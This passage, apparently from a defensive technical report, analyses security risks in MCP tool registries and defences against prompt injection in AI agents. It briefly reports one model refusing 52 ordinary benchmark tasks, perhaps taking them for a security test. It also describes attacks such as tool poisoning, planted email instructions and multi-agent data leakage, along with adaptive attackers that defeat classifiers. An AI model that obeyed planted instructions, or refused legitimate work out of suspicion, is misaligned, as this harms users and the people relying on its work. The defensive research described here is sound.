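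About half of the 8,900 servers (51.1%) had changed at least one of these fields. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", which means that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Some kinds of change matter much more than others:

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
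| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Most of the silent drift consists of rewritten descriptions, and a corrected typo would count. These descriptions are blurbs of up to 100 characters that help people browse the registry, not the tool descriptions that the model reads.

The 370 moved addresses are more relevant to security, because a new host can mean a new operator. Kraishan does not claim that any of the moves were malicious and expects most were routine. After a move, an installed client sends its traffic to the new host only if it looks up the address in the registry again, a condition Kraishan's paper leaves out. If the old address is saved in the settings of the application running the client, the client will keep using it, so a move mainly affects new users.

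Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. This may only be because carelessly run projects have more of both. The scanner was also unreliable, as only 56% of the alerts Kraishan checked by hand were correct.

The main limit of the census is that the registry does not record tool descriptions. A server could replace a harmless tool description with a poisoned one without changing its registry entry. The postmark-mcp update, which changed one line of code under the same package name, would not have stood out either. The census therefore measures how unstable the listings are but can't show how many rug pulls have happened.

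A second study suggests the registry is more stable. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the same registry between 30 April and 28 July 2026. Of the servers that appeared in enough snapshots to compare, 75.2% never changed their entry. On average, 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and the description changed in 3.3%.

The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version, which had no opportunity to change. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed, close to the 24.8% in Bharti's study. The studies use different periods and definitions, so the match is only approximate.

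Bharti's results also suggest that rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past would miss most of the servers that change next. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, but when Bharti ranked servers by their past changes, the top 5% included only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. The ranking also left out every new server, and new servers change most often.

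A better method is to store a hash of each text (a short fingerprint that changes if any character does) and recheck the entry when the hash changes. This would require about 39 checks a day for the whole registry, plus a regular review of every entry. A scanner Bharti operates had not been doing this, and 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) were for descriptions that were no longer published.

### Similar names and abandoned accounts

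Li and Gao studied a different risk, that a listing leads to the wrong person's server. In June and July 2025 they collected 67,057 entries from six registries: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store, Pulse MCP, Smithery and npm. They did not include the official registry.

The first four mostly link to code on GitHub, and the researchers found 1,379 dead links in them, including 212 to GitHub accounts that no longer existed. GitHub makes a deleted account's name available again after 90 days. An attacker could then register the name, recreate the missing project, and receive visitors from a listing that still looked genuine.

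Another 304 entries pointed to GitHub accounts whose owners had renamed them. GitHub forwards visitors to the new name, but the forwarding ends if someone registers the old name and recreates the project.

Together these are about 1% of the entries in the four registries. The researchers did not take over any accounts, and they counted a name as available if GitHub returned no user with that name. Some of the names may still have been within the 90-day waiting period. A server listed in two registries may also count twice. The figures are therefore a rough count of opportunities and don't show that attackers have used any.

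Li and Gao searched npm for "affix-squatting", in which an attacker adds a plausible ending to a real name, such as `package-mcp-server` beside `package-mcp`. They found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in this way. In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Many of these packages are probably legitimate, since several people can write a server for the same service, but users can't tell from the name which one is official.

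In a similar case in 2026, a package called mcp-server-postgres imitated the official server for the PostgreSQL database and sent details of the user's computer to an outside address during installation, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026). The address contained the word "canary", which suggests that the package may have been a researcher's experiment.

The study also found nine GitHub access tokens in setup examples that developers had posted on mcp.so, and five of the tokens still worked. Such a token could let an attacker add malicious tool descriptions to an honest developer's server. When the researchers repeated their search after reporting the problem, only one token remained, and it had expired.

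### Concentration among hosting companies

Remote servers also depend on the companies that carry their traffic. Sohail traced the network addresses of 76 working remote servers and found 65 of them (85.5%) on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. An outage or break-in there could affect many unrelated servers at once. The concentration was 0.736 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's market share. Regulators consider anything above 0.25 highly concentrated.

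The sample can't support that figure for remote MCP servers as a whole. It included 150 servers from Smithery and 29 from the official registry, and all 56 working Smithery servers used Smithery's own hosting domain. At least nine of the other 20 working servers were on Cloudflare's network, so the true share could be much lower than 85.5%. An address on that network also doesn't prove the server runs there, because many websites use Cloudflare only to protect machines located elsewhere.

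The date of the data is doubtful too. Sohail dates it to June 2025, but the earliest record in the official registry is from September 2025.

Most of the servers that Sohail reached required a credential before they would list their tools. This requirement keeps strangers out, but it also prevents a scanner without an account from detecting poisoned tool descriptions.

### What the remedies prove

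Five remedies address these problems, and each establishes something different:

| Remedy | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version | The host runs the same release as before | That the release is safe |
| Hashing tool descriptions | The descriptions match those the user approved | That the code behind them is unchanged |
| Signing tool definitions | Who published the definitions, and that nobody has altered them since | That the publisher is honest or the tool safe |
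| Verifying publishers | The publisher controls a particular account or domain | That the account is free of intruders |
| Using a private registry | Someone in the organisation approved the server | That the review was thorough |

Pinning would have protected a user who had installed version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp, because the host would not have moved to 1.0.16. But pinning also blocks fixes, so a user who had pinned mcp-remote at version 0.1.15 would have kept the command injection flaw that the next release fixed. Someone therefore has to review new versions and update the pin. The server's dependencies (the other packages it uses) also need pinning, because harmful code can arrive through them. Pinning a package does not protect users of a remote server, because the server's operator decides what code it runs.

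Hashing tool descriptions does work for remote servers. The client stores a hash when the user approves a tool and asks again if the description no longer matches. This would catch a description poisoned later, but not one malicious from the start. It would also have missed the postmark-mcp attack, since the harmful line was in the code. Honest developers change descriptions too, so users may tire of the warnings, as they can with approval prompts.

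A digital signature adds proof of which key signed a tool definition. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone alters the definition on the way to the client. But a valid signature doesn't show that the tool is safe, because a dishonest developer can sign a malicious tool, and so can someone who has stolen an honest developer's key.

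Sohail proposes publishing signed tool definitions in a public log that nobody can edit. Outsiders could then examine a server's tools without an account, and a client could check that the definitions it received match those in the log. Sohail presents this as future work and has not tested it.

Publisher verification is most useful against impersonation. Users could easily have told a listing under Postmark's own domain from a stranger's copy, although anyone who searched npm directly would not have seen that listing. Private registries go further by limiting employees to servers their company has reviewed. They work only if the host refuses servers from elsewhere, and the company has to repeat the review when a server changes.

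### What registries and clients have adopted

The official registry has adopted publisher verification and package ownership checks. Its maintainers have published a common interface so that companies and marketplaces can run their own registries. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, host applications should use those registries instead of the official one.

The registry does not scan code. In 2025 a maintainer told Socket, a software security company, that the project was deferring code scanning and measures against tool poisoning until after the first version. Kraishan's snapshot shows that the registry still did not record tool definitions in August 2026, so a client can't use it to check whether a tool has changed. Kraishan recommends that the registry record tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a different host.

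*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reported in April that MCP did not require signing, hashing or version pinning for tool definitions. Applications can add these protections themselves.

The evidence on the main clients is older. When Li and Gao tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline in 2025, all four accepted updated tool descriptions without checking them. That November, Huang and colleagues compared seven applications and found partial checks at best. These products change often, so a company choosing one now should test it by changing a tool description on a server it controls and seeing whether the application asks for approval again.

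## Training models and filtering inputs to resist manipulation

Developers train models to ignore instructions planted in content such as emails, and they add filters that look for such instructions before the model acts on them. Pinned versions and signed descriptions don't stop these attacks, because an unchanged server can correctly deliver a hostile email. Training and filtering can each lower the attack success rate, but neither can guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

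### Training the model

To train a model to resist prompt injection, a developer builds practice tasks. In one, a user might ask for a summary of an inbox in which one email tells the agent to forward all the others. The developer rewards the model for writing the summary and penalises it for forwarding anything. After many such tasks, the model is more likely to finish what the user asked for. It still takes in text and returns the same kinds of answers and tool calls, so the MCP connection does not have to change.

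Hand-written examples cover only attacks that developers thought of, so OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then trains its main models to resist GPT-Red's attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

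Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the developer's instructions first, then the user's, and text returned by tools last. The hierarchy works best when two instructions openly conflict. In OpenAI's August tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic.

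The ranking probably helps less with indirect attacks because a planted instruction need not contradict anything, and users sometimes want the agent to follow text from a low-ranked source, as in the earlier to-do list example. Tool descriptions pose a similar problem because they come from a third party, but the model must rely on them to use the tool.

A host can mark untrusted text without retraining the model. It puts a label at each end of a tool result, or a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way. Marking takes little extra work and can be used with any model, but the model still receives the text and may obey it. Encoding the whole passage separates it more clearly from the instructions, though a weaker model may misread it.

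### Classifiers and scanners

A classifier is a program, often a small model, that sorts text into categories. One built to detect prompt injection reads a tool description or tool result, sometimes together with the user's request, and returns a label or a score for how likely the text is to contain an attack. The host sets the threshold and decides what to do when a score exceeds it, such as withholding the text, asking the user or only recording a warning.

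Huang and colleagues name several existing filters. Azure Prompt Shields looks for prompt injection in real time, and LLM-Guard scans a model's inputs and outputs. Llama Guard 3 instead classifies inputs and responses as safe or unsafe. A filter for harmful content could let through a request to send the March invoices to a new address, because the request contains nothing unsafe in itself.

Anthropic runs classifiers at two points. Its "prompt injection probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In "auto mode", now the default in its coding tool Claude Code, a second classifier checks the model's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. This fairly describes the design, but an instruction that looks like ordinary work could get past both for the same reason.

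Other scanners run before installation. They read a server's tool descriptions, and often its code, and return warnings. Scanning then doesn't slow the agent down, and it can catch a poisoned description before any model reads it. But it can't examine content the agent receives later, such as emails, and its results go out of date when the server changes. Tests by Shaikh and Montaruli and by Chen and colleagues showed that scanners also miss many attacks and raise many false alarms.

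A filter can compare only the information available where it runs. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula et al., 2026) sorted attacks on MCP by the component that could stop each one earliest, then looked at which defences existed there. Most defences concentrated on tools, leaving persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain. The host gap matters most for prompt injection because a filter needs the user's request, the tool description and the proposed call to judge whether an action fits the task, and only the host has all three.

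### False alarms, delay and lost usefulness

A filter that seems accurate on single texts can still interrupt many tasks. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool results and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 harmless results during a task has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

Real attacks are also rare among the texts an agent reads. If one result in 10,000 contains an attack and the same classifier catches 95% of attacks, it will produce roughly 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. People who see that many false alarms soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

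Anthropic reports how much its probes reduce successful attacks, but its prompt-injection tables don't show how often the probes flag harmless results. OpenAI also reports robustness scores without saying how many ordinary tasks were completed. A company choosing a filter therefore has to measure both itself, on the emails and documents its agents handle.

Each check also takes time, because the host has to wait for the classifier before it passes the text on. If a check takes a fifth of a second, checking 50 results one after another adds ten seconds. Letting a model reason for longer before it acts also adds time, but it often improves resistance. In one of Anthropic's tests on agents that operate a computer through its screen, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.57% of the time without reasoning and 0.18% with it. MCPTox had found that attacks on one older model, Qwen3-32b, succeeded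 more often with reasoning.

A filter against one kind of misuse can also weaken protection against another. Claude Fable 5.1 has a classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking, which sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one set of coding tests, the older model answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier determined which model answered each request, and the diverted requests may have contained the more effective attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

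### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence on a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. The defences included trained models, marking methods and filters, and were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

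The study shows that a near-zero score on a fixed test is little evidence of how a defence will perform against a determined attacker. Anthropic cites it for this reason, warning that fixed datasets can create "a false sense of security". The study assumes an attacker with the time and access to try many variations, so the defences may still help against someone who copies an old attack from the internet.

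Later results from Anthropic's own models support the warning. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, has an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. For the system card (a developer's safety report) that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The second version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' reasoning switched on:

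| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because the attacker improved. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026), which was a reasonable reading of the tests available at the time.

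The probes helped some models much more than others, cutting successful attacks by about four-fifths on Opus 5 but only about a fifth on Sonnet 5. For every model in the table, at least one attack still succeeded in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios with the probes on.

Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to do as well. Shade practised on the same scenarios it was later tested on, whereas an outsider rarely knows how a company has set up its agent and risks detection with every failed attempt. But the test also favoured the defender in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker who could practise against the current model and its probes might do better.

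### The figures from late 2026

The most widely used outside test is Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which covers coding, tool use and computer use. Gray Swan developed it with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, using attacks from public competitions in which people tried to manipulate leading models. Anthropic's version had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected partly because they worked against several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives results for 1,810 attacks.

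| Model | Test | Attempts | Adaptive? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 | No | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Within 15 | No | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's version | Within 15 | No | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | Within 15 | No | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks | Average per query | Automated attacker, related to the one used in training | 0.21% |
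| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing, without probes | 10 per scenario | No, written against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing, with auto mode | 10 per scenario | No, as above | 0% |

All these figures date from September, and newer models have since appeared. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The table's only figure for a Google model comes from a competitor and predates the Gemini 4 series.

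The models in the first four rows ran with different protections, so the rows are not a ranking. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection, though their misuse classifiers could still route a request to an older model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the result for a version with safeguards on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through those companies' public services, which may include extra filters.

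A model's score also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Models that competitors attacked directly tend to score worse because some of the attacks were made for them, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison. Adding attacks can also change a model's score. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the model's attack success rate within 15 attempts as 2.0%. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, which probably explains most of the rise, although it had also changed how the tests handled fallback to older models.

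OpenAI's internal score has a different weakness. The company trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and tested it with GPT-Red's automated evaluations, so the test attacks resembled those used in training. Astra's robustness score was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reached 99.99% on direct attacks. OpenAI also retired two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The Gray Swan result is more informative because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. Astra's figure there was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

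In the browsing test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded with auto mode on. If the attempts were independent, 1,100 failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. More importantly, people wrote those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to auto mode.

Benchmarks also differ in how difficult their attacks are. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, says this is the only known benchmark to have recorded a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a perfect score for Carbon on another benchmark partly reflects which attacks that benchmark used.

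Besides these percentages, a company's chance of suffering a breach depends on how often hostile text reaches the agent, which tools the agent has and how many times an attacker can try.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

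1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent resists 99% of attacks, p is 1%, and an attacker who makes 15 attempts has about a 14% chance of at least one success. The chance rises to about 50% with 69 attempts. An attacker who can send email for free may well make 200 attempts, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance for 200 attempts to about 18%.

The formula is exact only if every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another. It can be far off, as Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 show. In a test of computer use with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 79% by the eighth attempt and be nearly 100% by the 200th. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

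The likely reason is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's later test of computer use has 14 scenarios, and 78.6% matches 11 successes out of 14. If so, extra attempts achieved nothing in the other three. For example, suppose p is 2% in half of all scenarios and zero in the rest, so that the average is 1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker succeeds in about 49% of scenarios, well below the 87% expected if p were 1% in every scenario.

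This is reassuring only for users whose set-up is hard to attack. In the easy half of the example, an attacker has a 98% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. A company can't tell from an average over scenarios which half it is in.

Other departures from independence help the attacker. An attacker who can see how the agent responded will improve the next attempt, so p rises with each attempt. Shade works this way during training. The defender can also use what earlier attempts reveal, by blocking a sender after the first alert, which reduces n. A host that drops every flagged message without telling anyone gives up that advantage.

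Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. If the agents behind those inboxes run the same model with the same settings, they will respond similarly, so the email may fail almost everywhere or succeed almost everywhere. In this case, the formula would overstate the chance of at least one success but badly understate the chance of hundreds.

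### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

According to SuperAlign, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that models may never be completely protected against prompt injection, because current designs can't reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder writes that OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025. Training can make a model less likely to obey instructions planted in its input, but nobody can check every possible wording in advance.

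Attack success rates have nevertheless fallen quickly. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's rate within 15 attempts is less than a third of its predecessor's, and Fable 5.1's rate is 1.0%, down from 6.5% for Fable 5. In the September test of computer use, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers, after the model resisted every attack in 129 scenarios.

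These results are consistent with the warning, because they measure how often known or practised attacks succeed, while the warning is about whether someone can always find another. The stronger version of Shade found one that worked in nearly every coding scenario, including those for a model that had looked close to immune two months earlier. The improvement is still valuable because most attackers will not have a specially trained system, and an attack that requires one is a much smaller threat than an attack anyone with an email account could carry out.

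Trained models and classifiers offer no guarantee against wording that nobody has tried, so a company relying on them has to assume that an attack will occasionally get through. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that summarises public reviews, but it isn't for one that can pay invoices unless something other than the model limits what a manipulated agent can do.

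## Limits enforced outside the model

A developer can instruct a model never to delete files, or can leave the delete function out of its tools. The instruction fails if a hostile email manipulates the model into ignoring it, which can happen. Leaving out the function prevents deletion even when the model is manipulated, provided no other tool can delete files. A tool that runs arbitrary commands can delete them, so including one may undo the benefit of removing narrower tools.

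### Narrower tools and permissions

For an agent, least privilege starts with the list of tools. An agent that answers questions about a calendar needs a tool for listing events but none for cancelling them. If the agent has to send email, the developer can write a tool that sends only to addresses in the company directory. The host can also withhold tools that make changes until a task requires them.

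The access a task needs depends on how the agent does it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of a report that an agent could prepare on the company's own machines or by sending a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the first would need fewer. They propose that an agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and ask for more only if it finds none.

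A limit can also be lost when one system passes a permission to another. In another of their examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the software turns this into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would still deliver any message to anyone. Some component therefore also has to check the recipient and the content.

### Credentials, sandboxes and network rules

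Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In the Cline case, someone published the altered program using a token that Cline had failed to revoke eight days earlier. A token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

A stronger measure is to keep credentials away from the agent. A separate program holds them, checks each requested operation and carries it out. The agent then has no password or token to reveal, although an attacker can still try to make it request a harmful operation.

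Sandboxing limits the damage a local server can do. A server for editing project notes, for example, might get access to one folder and no network connection. If the server turned out to be malicious, or had a path traversal flaw, it could damage the notes but not read the user's SSH keys. Users can't sandbox a remote server.

An operator can restrict a server's network access to a list of permitted destinations. This stops a calendar server from sending data to an unlisted address, but not from misusing a permitted one. The postmark-mcp server added a hidden recipient to legitimate emails, so a rule allowing traffic only to the email service would have let the copies through. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) notes that an agent connected to several servers can also carry data between networks that a company meant to keep apart.

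### Gateways and logs

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call before passing it on. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) describes one built for AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It applies two fixed rules:

- Every destination, such as an email address, bank account or web address, must appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory.
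- A high-risk action, such as deleting something or changing a password, requires a matching word in the user's request.

The directory dates from before the attack, so a stranger can't get onto it by sending an email. When the gateway refuses a call, the agent receives an error with the reason and may try something else, so the gateway has to check each new attempt too.

Such rules are predictable but crude. The first would block a reply to a new customer whose address the user hadn't typed. The second could allow a deletion after the user wrote "don't delete anything", if the gateway checked only for the word "delete".

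Checking calls one at a time also fails to enforce limits that apply to a whole task. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase and an agent that delegates the purchase to two others, each allowed to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, the gateway must reserve the item for one agent before either can buy it. If a purchase request times out, the gateway must also treat the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened, because a second attempt could buy it again.

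Gateways are a natural place to keep logs. If an agent uses an employee's account, the log of the service it calls may show only that the employee deleted a record. A useful log lists the person who made the request, the agent that acted for them, the tool and its arguments, and anyone who approved the call. Hou and colleagues propose attaching identity and delegation details to every MCP operation, but the design has no measured results. Logs help people reconstruct an attack but do not stop it, and Errico and colleagues warn that an attack can resemble normal use.

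### Separating the plan from untrusted data

A gateway checks calls from a model that may already have read hostile text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps such text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

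Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise this week's emails about an office move and send the summary to amira@example.com:

1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program:

```python
emails = search_email("office move", since="Monday")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="amira@example.com", body=summary)
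```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the emails. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It cannot call tools. If one email contains instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger, this model may fall for them, but it can only return text.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with the emails it came from and with who may read them. Anything computed from the summary inherits these labels.
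5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The address came from the user, so the stranger did not choose it. If the policy lets Amira read the emails behind the summary, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it blocks the call.

The hostile email cannot add a line to the program, though it can still make the summary wrong.

The labels matter more if the user asks the agent to send the summary to "whoever is organising the move". The second model then has to find an address in the emails, and an attacker may have supplied one. The program still contains a single send command, so the fixed plan offers no protection. But the label shows that the address came from an email, so a policy can block the message.

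Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, report that a similar system called FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo when suitable policies were switched on, but that some attacks succeeded without them.

### What the 2026 tests found

CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences in its original AgentDojo tests and reduced the number of completed tasks comparatively little, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. Later tests have confirmed that it is secure but found a larger drop in completed tasks.

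*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that rewrote its attacks after seeing which ones succeeded. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent, which restricts tool calls with a policy that it updates during the task, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points.

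In another test with newly generated attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter that let 7.5% of attacks through, the agent completed 90%. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only about 40 cases.

CaMeL fails some tasks mainly because it plans before reading the data. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, the planning model can't determine in advance which tools the list will require. It also needs the format of each tool's reply in advance, but an MCP tool description like the earlier calendar example gives only the input format.

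Using several agents also creates a security problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, all using CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its instructions to the third agent, which treated them as a trusted request and sent private data to an attacker. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately.

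They tested it on an adapted version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases per model. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack:

| Model and tasks | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, adapted AgentDojo | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
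| GPT-5.5, industrial maintenance | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, adapted AgentDojo | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, industrial maintenance | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1, adapted AgentDojo | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

The third row covers only 45 tasks because Fable 5 refused the other 52, perhaps because it took them for a security test. GPT-5.5 lost about 20 points on one set of tasks and Fable 5 lost about 20 on the other, which is hard to reconcile with Peters-Gill and colleagues' description of the loss in performance as modest for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so for that model the test shows a loss in performance but no benefit from the defence. The researchers used no security policies, and adding them could block more tasks.

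ROPE instead lets the agent read everything and change its plan. Before the task starts, a model that sees only trusted information decides which sources may supply each sensitive value, such as a recipient or a bank account. Ordinary code then checks those values whenever the agent tries to change something or send data out. For instance, if the user asks the agent to reply to Lily, her address may come from an email that the mail system has verified as hers, but not from a web page.

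*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested its defence on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often force an agent to change its plan. Attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. With CaMeL, it completed none, although this may partly reflect how the researchers set CaMeL up. All four models tested were old by the time the study appeared in August. The ROPE and AutoDojo studies share a lead author, so AutoDojo's favourable results for ROPE are not independent evidence.

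The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that existing methods for tracking data also add substantial delay, which makes them less practical for agents that must respond quickly.

### What the designs guarantee

None of these designs guarantees that an agent is safe in general. Each rules out a particular kind of manipulation, under stated assumptions:

| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
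|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | Untrusted data cannot add a tool call that the plan did not contain | The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and the agent works alone |
| CaMeL with policies | As above, and data cannot go where the policies forbid | The policies are right, and the interpreter tracks every way one value can influence another |
| multi-CaMeL | The plan stays fixed across a hierarchy of agents | No untrusted data enters the instructions that one agent gives another |
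| ROPE | A protected value must appear in the user's request or identity details, in content from a source the user named, or in the user's own records | The platform identifies sources correctly, the records are sound, and the list of sensitive values is complete |

A plan can contain branches, and untrusted data may determine which one the program takes. For example, if the plan pays invoices marked "approved" and queries the rest, an attacker who can change an invoice's marking can trigger a payment.

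The assumption about the interpreter does not fully hold. Garby and colleagues, cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influences, so a value that depends on untrusted data may keep a trusted label. The problem is in the current software and also affects multi-CaMeL.

For MCP, the most serious assumption is that tool descriptions can be trusted. CaMeL's planning model reads them as trusted text, FIDES also assumes they are trustworthy, and ROPE excludes malicious descriptions from its guarantee. These designs therefore protect against a malicious email delivered by a trustworthy server, but they do not guarantee protection against tool poisoning. A company that uses one still has to vet its servers and check their tool descriptions for changes.

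### When to ask a person

Human approval can catch some of what fixed rules miss, but only if the prompt shows the recipient in full, the amount or file involved, and every argument. The prompt also needs to show where a doubtful value came from, because an address may look ordinary until the user learns that it came from a stranger's email. When an agent requests a new permission, Zhou and Zhang recommend explaining what extra access it would give and whether a less intrusive option exists.

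As the postmark-mcp case showed, a prompt can't reveal what a server does after it receives the call.

Costa and colleagues also warn of approval fatigue but do not measure it. Other evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as the "Always Allow" habit that Invariant Labs described. The problem is plausible because hostile calls may be rare. If one call in 10,000 is hostile, someone who reviews 200 calls a week would see a hostile one about once a year.

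Asking people for approval less often should therefore make each request more useful. *Flowsh* (2026), a command line for agents that tracks where data comes from, runs safe commands without asking and asks for approval only when a command violates policy. In its test, no attacks succeeded when nobody approved the violations. In practice, its security also depends on how often people approve a violation by mistake.

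A company could divide actions along these lines:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading data the task needs, with no way to send it out | Run without asking |
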